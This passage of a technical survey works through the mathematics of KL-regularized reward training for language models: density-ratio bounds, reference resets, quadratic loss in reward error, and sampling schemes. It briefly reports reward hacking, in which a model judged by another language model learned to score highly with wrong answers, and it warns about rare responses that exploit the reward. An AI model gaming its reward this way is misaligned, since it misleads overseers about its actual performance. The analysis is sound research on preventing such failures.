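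| β | Bound e^(1/β) | Ratio, p = 0.01 | Success, p = 0.01 | Ratio, p = 10⁻⁶ | Success, p = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.67 | 0.027 | 2.72 | 0.0000027 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60.0 | 0.600 | 148 | 0.00015 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6 | 0.9955 | 21,552 | 0.022 |
| 0.05 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 100.0 | 0.9999998 | 998,000 | 0.998 |

At β = 0.1, the optimal policy almost always solves the first problem. The ratio is almost at its ceiling of 1/p = 100, and the exponential bound e^(1/β) is about 220 times too large. The policy still almost always fails the second problem, where the ratio is close to the exponential bound. In general, the ratio is at most the smaller of e^(1/β) and 1/p, and at least half that value.

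The two regimes meet where the optimal policy succeeds half the time. Setting the odds to 1 gives 1/β = log((1 − p)/p), or

β = 1/log((1 − p)/p) ≈ 1/log(1/p) for small p.

This crossover is at β = 0.22 for p = 0.01 and at β = 0.072 for p = 10⁻⁶. If a correct response earns R instead of 1, the crossover is R times as large. The crossover depends on p only through its logarithm, so dividing p by ten thousand, from 0.01 to 10⁻⁶, makes the crossover only about three times smaller. Success changes abruptly around the crossover. With p = 10⁻⁶, it climbs from 10% to 90% as β falls from 0.086 to 0.062.

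A single value of β therefore has very different effects on different models and problems. Dymetman computes the β at which the optimal policy succeeds 90% of the time. It is 0.23 if the reference succeeds 10% of the time and 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. If the reference already succeeds 90% of the time, no finite β works, because any finite β raises the success rate above 90%. He suggests choosing a target success rate, estimating the reference's success rate p from a batch of its responses, and computing β from the two.

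Developers can also change the objective so that hard problems get a weaker penalty. In *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) replace the expected reward with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent responses is correct. The optimal policy keeps its exponential form, but β becomes

β_eff = β / [ k·(1 − p*)^(k−1) ].

With k = 8 and β = 0.1, this equation gives a success probability of 0.23 for the one-in-a-million problem, ten times the value under the ordinary objective. For a problem that the reference solves half the time, the success probability rises only to 0.56, compared with 0.99995 under the ordinary objective. A second correct response among the eight adds nothing to pass@k, so moving away from the reference gains little on problems that the reference often solves.

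When p = 1 or p = 0, the formula gives the reference itself as the optimal policy, because all responses the reference can produce earn the same reward. If p = 0, these responses are all wrong, so success is zero at any β. A* should then contain all of them, since it is the set of the best responses the reference can produce. The order of the two limits matters because success tends to 1 as β shrinks with p fixed above zero, but tends to 0 as p shrinks with β fixed. A language model normally gives every text some positive probability, so p is rarely exactly zero, but if p = 10⁻⁵⁰, β must be below 0.009 before the optimal policy solves the problem half the time.

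### An infinite distance to the limit

As β shrinks, π* converges to the limiting policy in both total variation distance and the divergence KL(limit‖π*). Total variation distance is the largest difference in the probability two policies give to any set of responses. With right-or-wrong rewards, the distance is 1 − p* and the divergence is log(1/p*). Both are about 0.0045 when p = 0.01 and β = 0.1.

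Yet Dymetman points out that the divergence in the other direction, KL(π*‖limit), is infinite at every positive β. This is because the optimal policy always gives a little probability to wrong responses, which have zero probability under the limiting policy.

Maximizing J is the same as minimizing KL(π‖π*), but this divergence can't be used to train towards the limit of π* directly. The limit gives wrong responses zero probability, while language models generally give them some, so the divergence from the limit is infinite for good and bad models alike. The training objective stays finite as β shrinks because it multiplies the divergence from π* by β. For a policy that succeeds with probability v < 1, KL(π‖π*) grows roughly as (1 − v)/β, so its product with β tends to 1 − v, the policy's shortfall in raw reward.

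### The cost in raw reward

The penalty makes the optimal policy give up some reward, and the limiting policy provides a bound on how much. The limiting policy earns r_max at a divergence of log(1/ρ), so its regularized objective is r_max − β·log(1/ρ). Since π* maximizes J,

E_π*[r] − β·KL(π*‖π_ref) ≥ r_max − β·log(1/ρ).

The divergence on the left is nonnegative, and dropping it gives

r_max − E_π*[r] ≤ β·log(1/π_ref(A*)).

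Over many prompts, the average loss is at most β times the average of log(1/π_ref(A*)). Because of the logarithm, the bound for a reference model that writes a best response once in a million tries is only three times as large as for one that does so once in a hundred.

With right-or-wrong rewards, this bound falls below 1 at β = 1/log(1/p), which is almost exactly the crossover. Above the crossover the bound allows any loss, and just below it the bound is still very loose. For p = 10⁻⁶ and β = 0.05, it allows a loss of 0.69, while the true loss is 0.002. The true loss is 1 − p*, which is at most e^(−1/β)/p and so shrinks exponentially in 1/β. The loss is larger with graded rewards, because π* can still put probability on responses that score slightly below the best. In the question about the sky at β = 0.05, the bound is 0.23 and the loss is 0.029, nearly all of it from the answer that scores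 0.8.

### Continuous responses

For an image generator or a robot that chooses joint angles, the response is a list of real numbers, and no single response has positive probability. If only one response is best, π_ref(A*) is zero and the ceiling 1/π_ref(A*) is infinite, so the ratio, now of probability densities, can grow without limit as β falls.

Suppose the reference draws a vector a from the standard normal distribution in d dimensions and the reward is −‖a‖²/2, so that the best response is the origin. Multiplying the reference density by exp(r/β) gives

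π*(a) ∝ exp( −(1 + 1/β)·‖a‖²/2 ),

a normal distribution with variance 1/(1 + 1/β) in each direction. Its density is highest at the origin, where the ratio to the reference is

(1 + 1/β)^(d/2).

At β = 0.1, the maximum density ratio is 3.3 in one dimension, about 161,000 in ten and about 10^52 in a hundred. The ratio is finite at every β, but the bound exp(R/β) is infinite because the reward has no lower limit. For a fixed number of dimensions, the ratio grows only as a power of 1/β. The loss in raw reward is (d/2)·β/(1 + β), or roughly βd/2 for small β, so it falls much more slowly than the exponentially decreasing loss for right-or-wrong rewards.

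A more general bound explains the power law. Choose any margin δ ≥ 0 and keep in Z only the responses whose reward is within δ of the best. Each contributes a factor of at least exp((r_max − δ)/β), so

C ≤ exp(δ/β) / π_ref( responses with reward at least r_max − δ ).

Setting δ = 0 gives the ceiling 1/π_ref(A*), and setting δ = R gives exp(R/β). A value of δ in between can give a tighter bound than either. In the question about the sky at β = 0.1, δ = 0.2 gives a bound of 74, while the true ratio is 42 and the ceiling is 100. In the normal example, the probability of a reward within β of the best shrinks as β^(d/2), so setting δ = β gives a bound that grows at the same rate as the true ratio.

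Text is discrete, but a learned reward model can make it behave much like the continuous case, because it gives responses real-valued scores that seldom tie exactly. A* may then contain a single long text with a probability of perhaps 10⁻⁵⁰, and the ratio can keep growing as β shrinks, until β is far below the small gaps between the top scores.

### Resetting the reference

Instead of lowering β, developers can keep β fixed and periodically replace the reference with the model they have trained so far. If each stage reaches its exact optimum, the first stage gives a policy proportional to π_ref·exp(r/β). The second multiplies this by exp(r/β) again, and after k stages the policy is

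π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp( k·r(y)/β ).

The policy after k stages is the optimum for the original reference with coefficient β/k. The density ratio is at most exp(R/β) for each stage and exp(kR/β) over all k stages. The ceiling 1/π_ref(A*) does not change.

On the one-in-a-million problem with β = 0.2, the probability of a correct response is 0.00015 after one stage, 0.022 after two, 0.77 after three and 0.998 after four. Each stage makes a correct response at most about 148 times as likely as before, but the four together make it about 998,000 times as likely. A learner that samples from its current policy sees correct responses much more often in the later stages, but in the first stage it still needs about a million samples, on average, to see one.

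Training for k stages at β has the same exact solution as one stage at β/k, but the two can give different results in experiments. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained small models to summarize Reddit posts and scored the summaries with a separate, stronger reward model. A one-billion-parameter model beat the human-written summaries 62% of the time with a fixed reference and 78% of the time with resets. No fixed value of β matched the resets. Two of the other three models also improved, by 8 and 16 percentage points, while the last scored 82% either way. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to the course of training, which with resets ends in regions where small parameter changes matter less and the reward model is more accurate. Since both procedures have the same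 family of exact solutions, the difference also means that at least one of them did not reach its solution.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that training can lose coverage on the way to an optimum that has it. The paper studies REINFORCE, which follows the gradient of the expected reward. Its example has one prompt, exact gradients, and a starting model that writes a best response with probability at least 1/6. Expected reward rises throughout, but the probability of the best response first falls until it is exponentially small. The gradient that would raise it again also becomes tiny, and the number of steps needed to get within ε of the highest reward grows exponentially in 1/√ε.

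A KL penalty towards the starting model does not prevent the policy's probability on the best responses from collapsing. To keep the final loss to ε, the KL coefficient β must be of order ε, and a penalty this weak pulls the policy back only after the collapse. The exact optimum π* does not have this problem, because it always gives the best responses at least as much probability as the reference does.

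With resets, each stage can use a strong penalty and still contribute to a large total change. Huang and colleagues allow each stage to miss its exact optimum slightly. Let C_base be the average over prompts of 1/π_ref(A*), and let T be the number of stages. If the divergence of each stage's policy from that stage's optimum is at most 1/(64·C_base·T²·log(eT)), the final policy's expected reward is within

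β·log(2·C_base)/T

of the highest possible. For most prompts, every policy along the way also writes best responses at least half as often as the starting model did. With C_base = 6, T = 100 and β = 1, the final loss is at most 0.025 and the coverage statement holds for at least 79% of prompts, but each stage must come within about 5 × 10⁻⁸ of its optimum.

For policies with a fixed set of features, Huang and colleagues show that a simplified version of a standard training algorithm meets this requirement. The number of gradient steps it needs grows as C_base/ε³, up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the features. They do not prove this for full neural networks. They observe that developers commonly take only one to four gradient steps on each batch, far fewer than the theory requires.

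Training software sometimes moves the reference at every update. When language-model agents are trained on long tasks, some machines generate responses with an older copy of the model while others train the newest copy. Zhang measures the KL penalty from the copy that generated the data, so no separate reference model is needed. When the reward scores a whole response, the optimum for a single update makes no response more than exp(R/β) times as likely as it was under that copy. The guarantee relative to the original model weakens with every update, as it does with deliberate resets.

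### What happens in real training runs

Not all training recipes use a fixed reference. According to Huang and colleagues, the reasoning projects DeepSeek-R1 and ProRL reset the reference periodically, and the Kimi K1.5 and K2 models learn from probability ratios to the current policy, which has a similar effect. DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero drop the KL penalty, and Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo among the models trained without it. Without the penalty, β is zero and the bound exp(R/β) is infinite. The limit 1/π_ref(A*) no longer applies either, because a policy that always repeats one correct solution is as good as any other policy with perfect success.

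Dropping the penalty seems to do harm with some rewards but not others. Ackermann and colleagues trained two small models on grade-school mathematics, first with a rule that checks the answer and then with another language model as the judge. With the rule, the smaller model reached 52% accuracy without a penalty and 44% with one, while the larger reached about 72% to 73% either way. With the judge, the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9% without a penalty, because the model had learned to get high scores for wrong answers. With a penalty, its accuracy rose to 55.5%.

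Some evidence also supports resets in rule-based training. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes a method that gradually moves a model's reasoning into a new language and adds a KL penalty and reference resets late in training. Removing the penalty and resets together substantially reduced performance, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

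Some training methods also rescale the reward, which changes the effective β. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common one, samples several responses to each prompt and divides their rewards by the standard deviation within the group. If 1% of the responses to a problem are correct, the standard deviation is about 0.1. The gap between the rewards for correct and incorrect responses then grows from 1 to about 10, as if β were ten times smaller, and this gap changes as the model improves.

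Very small coefficients also make the optimal policy impossible to find in a real training run. At β = 0.01, the crossover is at p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so the exact optimum would usually solve any problem that the reference solves more often than that. But a run that samples a few thousand responses to a problem near the crossover will almost certainly produce no correct ones, so the number of samples limits what the model learns long before the penalty does.

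Researchers have tested what reward training adds by comparing a trained model with its base model over many attempts. Matrenok and colleagues summarize 2025 work by Yue and colleagues and by Song and colleagues, which found that trained models do much better on a single attempt, but their lead often shrinks or reverses as the number of attempts grows. Dymetman also notes that trained models sometimes solve fewer problems than the base model over many attempts. Many researchers conclude that reward training mostly concentrates probability on solutions the base model already finds.

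With a correct checker, the exact optimum's success probability p* is at least the reference's p on every problem, so its chance of at least one success in k attempts, 1 − (1 − p*)^k, is at least as high as the reference's for every k. A trained model that does worse than its base model on some problems, however many attempts it gets, has therefore not reached the optimum for those problems.

Dymetman shows one way training can miss the optimal policy, using a model small enough to compute exactly. The model writes sequences of three symbols, and a sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match. The starting model succeeds about 35% of the time, so the exact optimum makes no sequence more than about 2.9 times as likely as before. But the trained model can't represent this optimum because it chooses its last symbol without access to the first. At β = 0.1 it puts 97% of its probability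 on one correct sequence, which makes that sequence more than five times as likely as before. This exceeds the 2.9 limit even though gradient ascent maximized J as far as it could under that restriction. When Dymetman removed the restriction, training from the starting model still collapsed at small β, but starting from a solution for a larger β greatly reduced the collapse.

Accuracy on hard problems can also fall during larger runs. Ackermann and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition mathematics, using a rule-based reward and no KL penalty. On the hardest fifth of the problem categories, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. On the easiest fifth, it kept rising, from 83.0% to 87.9%.

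Other researchers argue that reward training can add abilities. Huang and colleagues discuss when training does more than amplify existing behaviour, citing ProRL and a 2025 paper by Yuan and colleagues, which reports that models learn new skills by combining old ones. The formula for the optimum is consistent with part of this claim. If the base model solves a problem once in a million tries, it will normally fail every attempt in a test of a thousand, and so appear unable to solve it. The exact optimum at β = 0.05 solves the same problem 99.8% of the time. This would look like a new ability, even though the reference already covered the solution.

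## Why the loss grows with the square of the reward error

A learner fits an estimate r̂ of the true reward r, with error Δ = r̂ − r. If optimization succeeds, the learner arrives at the policy π̂ ∝ π_ref·exp(r̂/β), which is optimal for r̂. When Δ is small compared with β, the suboptimality of π̂ under the true reward is roughly proportional to Δ²/β, whereas older analyses of RLHF bounded it by an average of |Δ|. The fast rate comes from this squared dependence, because the mean squared error of a fitted reward falls as 1/n.

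### The older argument

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, start from an exact decomposition. Replacing r by r̂ in J(π*) and in J(π̂) changes the two values by the average error under each policy. What remains is the difference between the two policies on the estimated objective. Since π̂ maximizes that objective, the KL identity turns this difference into a divergence. For one prompt, the result is

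J(π*) − J(π̂) = E_π̂[Δ] − E_π*[Δ] − β·KL(π*‖π̂).

The last term is never positive, so an upper bound can leave it out. As Zhao and colleagues recount, the older analyses do so and then bound the two averages separately:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ E_π̂|Δ| + E_π*|Δ| ≤ 2C·E_ref|Δ| ≤ 2C·√( E_ref[Δ²] ).

Here C must bound the density ratios of both π* and π̂. The right-hand side falls as C/√n, which gives the slow rate of C²/ε² samples. If we pass from |Δ| to Δ² before changing to reference data, the bound becomes 2·√(C·E_ref[Δ²]), which reduces the requirement to C/ε² samples but leaves the dependence on ε unchanged.

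The average error under π̂ is hard to handle because the policy and the error depend on the same data. Xiong and colleagues use pessimism, subtracting an allowance for uncertainty from the estimated reward so that, with high probability, r̂ is nowhere above r. Then E_π̂[Δ] is at most zero, and only the error under π* matters. One version of their guarantee keeps the term −β·KL(π*‖π̂), but the rest of the bound still falls only as 1/√n.

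Leaving out the divergence does surprisingly little harm by itself. The loss equals β·KL(π̂‖π*), so the decomposition rearranges to

E_π̂[Δ] − E_π*[Δ] = β·[ KL(π̂‖π*) + KL(π*‖π̂) ].

For small errors, the two divergences are nearly equal, and the difference between the averages is about twice the loss. When Δ is small compared with β, the KL penalty keeps π̂ close to π*, so most of the error cancels in this difference. Taking absolute values loses the square because it treats the averages as unrelated and misses the cancellation.

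For the question of why the sky is blue, suppose the reward model scores the answer about the sea too high and all the others correctly. At β = 0.2, the quantities in the argument are as follows.

| Error on the sea answer | E_π̂\|Δ\| + E_π*\|Δ\| | E_π̂[Δ] − E_π*[Δ] | Loss in J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.044 | 0.0085 | 0.0044 |
| 0.01 | 0.0036 | 0.000074 | 0.000037 |

Making the error ten times smaller shrinks the first quantity by a factor of 12 and the loss by a factor of about 120.

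### An exact formula for the loss

To see where the square comes from, turn the error on gradually. For s between 0 and 1, let π_s be the optimal policy for the reward r + sΔ, so that π_0 = π* and π_1 = π̂. Its loss on the true objective is

L(s) = β·KL(π_s‖π*) = s·E_π_s[Δ] − β·log( Z_s/Z_0 ),

where Z_s is the normalizer for r + sΔ. Two derivatives are enough. The derivative of β·log Z_s is E_π_s[Δ], and the derivative of E_π_s[Δ] is Var_π_s(Δ)/β, because raising s shifts probability towards responses with larger errors. In L′(s) the two terms containing E_π_s[Δ] cancel, which leaves

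L′(s) = s·Var_π_s(Δ)/β.

Since L(0) = 0, integrating gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) = (1/β) · ∫₀¹ s·Var_π_s(Δ) ds.

With many prompts, both sides are averages over prompts. The slope L′(0) is zero because π* maximizes J, so a small error has no first-order effect on the loss. For small errors, the variance hardly changes with s, so the loss is close to Var_π*(Δ)/(2β).

The identity comes from the general theory of exponential families. *Guerra Interpolation and Optimal Transport* (Agliari, Barra and colleagues, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof for any finite set of outcomes and applies the identity to models of magnets. Replacing the paper's Δ with Δ/β and multiplying by β gives the formula above. *All in the Exponential Family* (2020) derives similar integral expressions for variational inference by treating the KL divergence as the remainder of a first-order Taylor expansion.

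Lemma 3.9 of Zhao and colleagues introduced this kind of bound to the theory of RLHF. It evaluates the variance at one intermediate reward, f = γ·r̂ + (1 − γ)·r with γ between 0 and 1, and concludes that

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (1/β) · E_π_f[Δ²].

The lemma also states an equality, in which the loss is Var_π_f(Δ)/β. Applying the mean value theorem to L gives γ·Var_π_f(Δ)/β instead, and the proof in their appendix does carry the factor γ. Without it the equality fails for small errors, where the loss is only about half the variance divided by β. The upper bound remains valid because γ is at most 1. The integral gives a bound that is better by a factor of two, since the weights s integrate to ½:

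J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (1/(2β)) · max over s of Var_π_s(Δ).

Intermediate policies are inconvenient because nobody trains or samples from them. If the largest and smallest errors on a prompt differ by at most β, a lemma in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) bounds the loss by 0.72·Var_π̂(Δ)/β, which involves only the learned policy.

If the error has the same sign everywhere, the bound also doesn't need the intermediate policies. When r̂ ≥ r everywhere, moving from π* to π̂ shifts probability towards larger overestimates, so the mean squared error is largest under π̂. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) uses a bound of this type for optimistic estimates. When r̂ ≤ r everywhere, the mean squared error is largest under π*, and the loss is at most E_π*[Δ²]/(2β). Pessimism can therefore have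 a fast rate while requiring coverage of π* alone.

### Errors that cost nothing

Adding the same number to the estimated reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change any of the variances in the formula. If a reward model scores every response 0.3 too high, the loss on that prompt is zero. The older bound, which adds up absolute errors, would allow a loss of 0.6.

This suits comparison data, which leave such an offset undetermined. If y and y′ are two independent responses from the reference, then

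E[ ( Δ(y) − Δ(y′) )² ] = 2·Var_ref(Δ).

The left-hand side is the mean squared error in the reward difference, the quantity a learner can estimate from comparisons. For the same reason, Hamidieh and colleagues subtract the average score within each prompt before fitting the weights for their predicted policies.

Large reward differences are also hard to estimate from comparisons. If people choose one response 99.3% of the time, its reward is higher by about 5, and if they choose it 99.8% of the time, by about 6. Telling these cases apart takes many comparisons. For rewards between 0 and B, Zhao and colleagues therefore have a factor of e^B in their sample sizes for comparisons, while the bound for ratings has B². They note that such an exponential factor is common in RLHF theory. It affects how fast the reward error shrinks, but the loss still grows with the square of that error.

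### Uniformly small errors

Suppose the estimate is within ε of the true reward for every response. The two averages in the older argument are then at most ε each, so the loss is at most 2ε. A quantity confined to an interval of length 2ε has variance at most ε², so the integral formula gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ ε²/(2β).

Hamidieh and colleagues prove both bounds, using Hoeffding's lemma for the quadratic one. With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the linear bound is 0.02 and the quadratic bound is 0.0005, which is 40 times smaller.

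At β = 0.001, the quadratic bound is 0.05 and the linear bound is still 0.02, so the linear bound is tighter. The two are equal when β = ε/4, which is 0.0025 here. For comparison, if the reference produces two responses equally often, their true rewards are 0.51 and 0.50, and the estimate swaps these scores, then the error is exactly 0.01 on each response and the loss is 0.01·tanh(0.005/β).

| β | Linear bound | Quadratic bound | Loss from swapping the scores |
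|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.0046 |
| 0.0025 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0096 |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.0100 |

At β = 0.1 the quadratic bound is almost exact. The estimate reverses the ranking, but the optimal policy gives the better response only 52.5% of the time, so the reversal changes little. At β = 0.001 the optimal policy almost always gives the better response and the learned policy the worse one, so the loss approaches the full reward gap of 0.01. Liu finds the same transition in problems with many steps, where the loss becomes quadratic once the error in the estimated long-run values falls below β.

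This example also shows that good coverage alone does not make the loss grow with the square of the error. The reference gives each response a probability of one half, so no policy can have a density ratio above 2, with or without a penalty. Without a penalty, swapping the scores still causes the full loss of 0.01, and halving both the reward gap and the error would only halve the loss. The square comes from the curvature of the KL term, which makes the optimal policy change gradually as the reward changes.

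### Moving the squared error to reference data

Usually, the only guarantee about a learned reward is that its squared error is small on average over the data, so we have to relate the variances under π_s to the variance under the reference.

The reward r + sΔ is a weighted average of r and r̂. If both have a range of at most R on a prompt, so does every reward in between. The density-ratio bound of exp(R/β) then applies to each π_s. A variance is never larger than the mean squared distance from any fixed number, and taking this number to be E_ref[Δ] gives

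Var_π_s(Δ) ≤ E_π_s[ ( Δ − E_ref[Δ] )² ] ≤ exp(R/β)·Var_ref(Δ).

Putting this into the integral yields

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ ( exp(R/β)/(2β) ) · Var_ref(Δ).

With many prompts, we compute the variance within each prompt and average it over prompts, and R is the largest range. The argument needs no coverage assumption because it uses only the ranges of the two rewards.

When the true reward belongs to a known class of N candidate functions with values between 0 and B, Zhao and colleagues show that least squares on n ratings has a mean squared error of order B²·log N/n. For an infinite class, N counts the functions needed to approximate all the others. With B = 1, suboptimality ε then takes on the order of

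exp(1/β)·log N/(β·ε)

ratings of reference responses. One of their corollaries has the same form, but assumes a coverage coefficient that bounds the density ratio of every policy within a KL distance of 2B/β from the reference. That is a strong assumption, but the proof uses it only for π_f, the optimal policy for an intermediate reward, so the bound exp(B/β) can take its place.

The exponential factor makes the guarantee weak at small β. Suppose R = 1 and the error has a standard deviation of 0.01 under the reference. The bound on the loss is 0.00074 at β = 0.5 but 11 at β = 0.1, which is useless for rewards between 0 and 1.

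Some of this growth reflects a real danger. Suppose all responses to a prompt are equally good, and the reward model scores all but one correctly and that one 1 too high. If the reference writes that response one time in a million, the standard deviation of the error is only 0.001. At β = 0.1, the learned policy writes the response 2.2% of the time and loses 0.019. At β = 0.05, those figures rise to 99.8% and 0.69. The small-error approximation Var_π*(Δ)/(2β) gives losses of only 0.000005 and 0.00001. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that this approximation can fail badly when the data lack a rare response that exploits the reward.

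If the errors on each prompt span at most β, the exponential factor can give way to the actual coverage coefficient C of π*. In that case, π_s makes no response more than e^s times as likely as π* does. Since the integral of s·e^s from 0 to 1 is exactly 1,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ Var_π*(Δ)/β ≤ (C/β)·Var_ref(Δ).

For a mathematics problem that the reference solves 20% of the time, C is at most 5. With β = 0.1 and the same standard deviation of 0.01, the bound is 0.005 instead of 11. But the condition has to hold for every response, including ones that never appear in the data, so a small average error is not enough. In two-stage sampling, the learner uses its initial data to reduce the error to the required level for every response.

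### Earlier fast rates

Fast rates for regularized objectives are older than their use in RLHF. *Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2018) studied bandits whose regularizer keeps the solution close to a known policy, and derived slow and fast rates depending on the problem's unknown complexity. It built on earlier work on regularized bandits without contexts.

*Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2023) uses the argument from curvature. The paper studies an agent that receives no reward and tries to make its path through an unknown environment as unpredictable as possible. Its method also applies to ordinary rewards with an entropy bonus, which is equivalent, up to a constant, to a KL penalty towards a uniform reference. The best value at each step is then a log-sum-exp of the estimated action values. This function is smooth, so the loss from errors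 in those values is at most half the square of the largest error when the entropy has weight 1. With weight β, this bound is divided by β, as in the quadratic bound for uniform errors.

Because this inequality involves the largest error, Tiapkin and colleagues need good estimates everywhere, which they get through exploration. The agent first learns a separate policy for reaching each state at each step, then collects data with a mixture of these policies. Coverage in their work therefore comes from how the agent gathers data, while in RLHF the density-ratio bound can provide it.

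With S states, A actions and H steps, their algorithm needs on the order of H⁸S⁴A/ε trajectories, up to logarithmic factors. Another algorithm in the same paper has a bound with leading term H³SA/ε². Ignoring constants and logarithms, with ten states and ten steps the fast 1/ε bound is smaller only when ε is below about 10⁻⁸.

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues extended the fast rate to KL-regularized bandits and RLHF and proved matching lower bounds. Their analysis averages the squared error over a policy's own responses. This suits language models because no learner can directly estimate the reward of every possible text.

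### The fast rate applies to J

Even when the loss in J is quadratic in the reward error, the change in raw reward can be linear. In the sky example, scoring the sea answer 0.1 too high lowers the expected raw reward by 0.047, from 0.653 to 0.607. J falls by only 0.0044, because π̂ also stays closer to the reference and incurs a smaller penalty. With an error of 0.01, the expected raw reward falls by 0.0041 and J by 0.000037. Since the drop in raw reward is roughly proportional to the error, it would typically shrink as 1/√n with n samples.

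When the reward error Δ is small, the raw reward changes by about Cov_π*(r,Δ)/β. If the estimate exaggerates the advantage of good responses, this covariance is positive, so the raw reward rises above that of π* even though J falls.

For someone who cares only about raw reward, making β small enough for the penalty to be negligible brings back the slow rate. In a one-step problem with a reference that is uniform over K responses, the penalty lowers raw reward by at most β·log K. Keeping this reduction below ε requires β to be about ε/log K, which turns the fast rate of 1/(β·ε) into log K/ε², even before counting any factor for coverage. Tiapkin and colleagues point out that, for this reason, their result does not contradict the known lower bound of order 1/ε² for unregularized problems, and Liu reaches the same conclusion for multi-step problems.

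## Learning online by two-stage, optimistic and greedy sampling

A learner that samples only from the reference gets most of its feedback on responses a better policy would seldom write. An online learner can also collect feedback on responses from its own improving policy. Theorists have analysed three simple ways to do this, all of which reach the fast rate for J. They differ in what they assume about the reference and in how quickly the amount of data they need grows as β shrinks. All three assume the learner can compute the exact optimal policy for any reward estimate. The bounds also assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, unless R appears, and that the true reward belongs to a known class of N candidate functions.

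### Two-stage sampling

Zhao and colleagues proposed two-stage sampling in 2024. The inputs are β, the reference model and the class of candidate rewards.

1. Draw m responses from the reference, have people rate them, and fit an estimate r̂₀ by least squares.
2. Compute the intermediate policy π_mid ∝ π_ref·exp(r̂₀/β).
3. Draw n responses from π_mid and have people rate them.
4. Fit a new estimate r̂ to all m + n ratings and output π̂ ∝ π_ref·exp(r̂/β).

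The first stage only has to bring the error below β at every response. After m ratings, the mean squared error on reference data is of order (log N)/m, and the squared error at any single response is at most D² times as large, so about D²(log N)/β² ratings are enough.

The second stage works because π_mid is then close to every policy in the analysis. The variance formula for the loss involves the optimal policies for rewards f between r and r̂. Both r̂ and r̂₀ are within β of r, so f and r̂₀ differ by at most 2β at any response. The ratio of the two policies is

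π_f(y)/π_mid(y) = exp( (f(y) − r̂₀(y))/β ) · Z_mid/Z_f,

and each of the two factors is at most e². No response is more than e⁴ ≈ 55 times as likely under π_f as under π_mid, which gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (e⁴/β) · E_mid[ (r̂ − r)² ].

The second batch came from π_mid itself, so this mean squared error is of order log N/n. About log N/(β·ε) further ratings bring the suboptimality down to order ε.

Apart from log N and constants, the total number of samples is D²/β² + 1/(β·ε). Coverage appears only in the first term because it affects how many samples the learner needs to reduce the error to β, but not how many it then needs to reduce the loss to ε. When Zhao and colleagues assume bounded density ratios instead of a finite D², their bound is C/(β·ε). If D² and C are both 100, with β = 0.1 and ε = 0.0001, the first bound is 110,000 and the second is 10 million. They leave open whether density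 ratios also allow a bound with a separate coverage term.

This result requires D² to be finite at every response, including responses that no good policy generates, and the KL penalty does not ensure this. For a linear reward, D² can be on the order of the number of features, but for language it is enormous if the rewards of different responses are unrelated.

The algorithm suits human labelling because the policy that generates the responses changes only once. When the feedback consists of comparisons, the learner samples both responses in each pair from the reference model in the first stage and from π_mid in the second.

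Zhao and colleagues also ran a small simulation with ten-dimensional prompts, five possible responses and a uniform reference. Sampling half the data in each stage gave much smaller suboptimality than sampling all of it from the reference. But a uniform reference over five responses covers every policy with a ratio of at most 5, so the simulation does not test the method where coverage is poor.

### Optimism

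*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye et al., 2025) drops the coverage assumption. Its algorithm is a KL-regularized version of upper confidence bound (UCB) methods, which act as if every uncertain option were as good as the data allow. In each round, the learner fits r̂ to all ratings so far and adds a bonus b. It then draws a response from the policy proportional to π_ref·exp((r̂ + b)/β) and has it rated.

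The bonus is b(x,y) = min{ 1, w·U(x,y) }, where

U(x,y)² = sup over candidates g and h of [ g(x,y) − h(x,y) ]² / ( λ + Σ_i [ g(x_i,y_i) − h(x_i,y_i) ]² ).

The sum runs over the data so far, λ is a small positive constant, and w² is of order log(N·T). U² is like D², but it uses the learner's own data instead of an average over reference data. If there is one prompt, the rewards of its responses are unrelated, and λ = 1, then a response that people have rated k times has U² = 1/(1 + k), so its bonus shrinks as it receives more ratings.

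With high probability, the bonus is large enough that r̂ + b is at least r everywhere. The error Δ = r̂ + b − r then lies between 0 and 2b. As with any estimate that is never too low, the mean squared error is largest under the learner's own policy π_t, so the loss in round t is at most

(1/β) · E_π_t[Δ²] ≤ (4/β) · E_π_t[b²].

Adding up the rounds requires a limit on the sum of U². The eluder dimension, d, is the largest possible value of Σ min{1, U²} over T rounds. It measures how often new data can be hard to predict from earlier data. In the example with one prompt, each response contributes at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ⋯, so with six responses and 10,000 rounds, the sum is at most about 48. For a linear reward, d is roughly the number of features, up to a logarithmic factor.

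The resulting regret is of order

d·log(N·T)/β.

Earlier analyses summed the bonuses, not their squares. In the six-response example, the sum of U can reach about 480 and grows as √T, while the sum of U² grows as log T.

The bound has no factor of exp(1/β) because it measures the error under π_t, the same policy that generates the data for that round. The proof therefore needs no density ratio to convert an error under one policy into an error under another. The fast rate of optimistic sampling comes from the curvature of the KL penalty and does not rely on coverage by the reference model.

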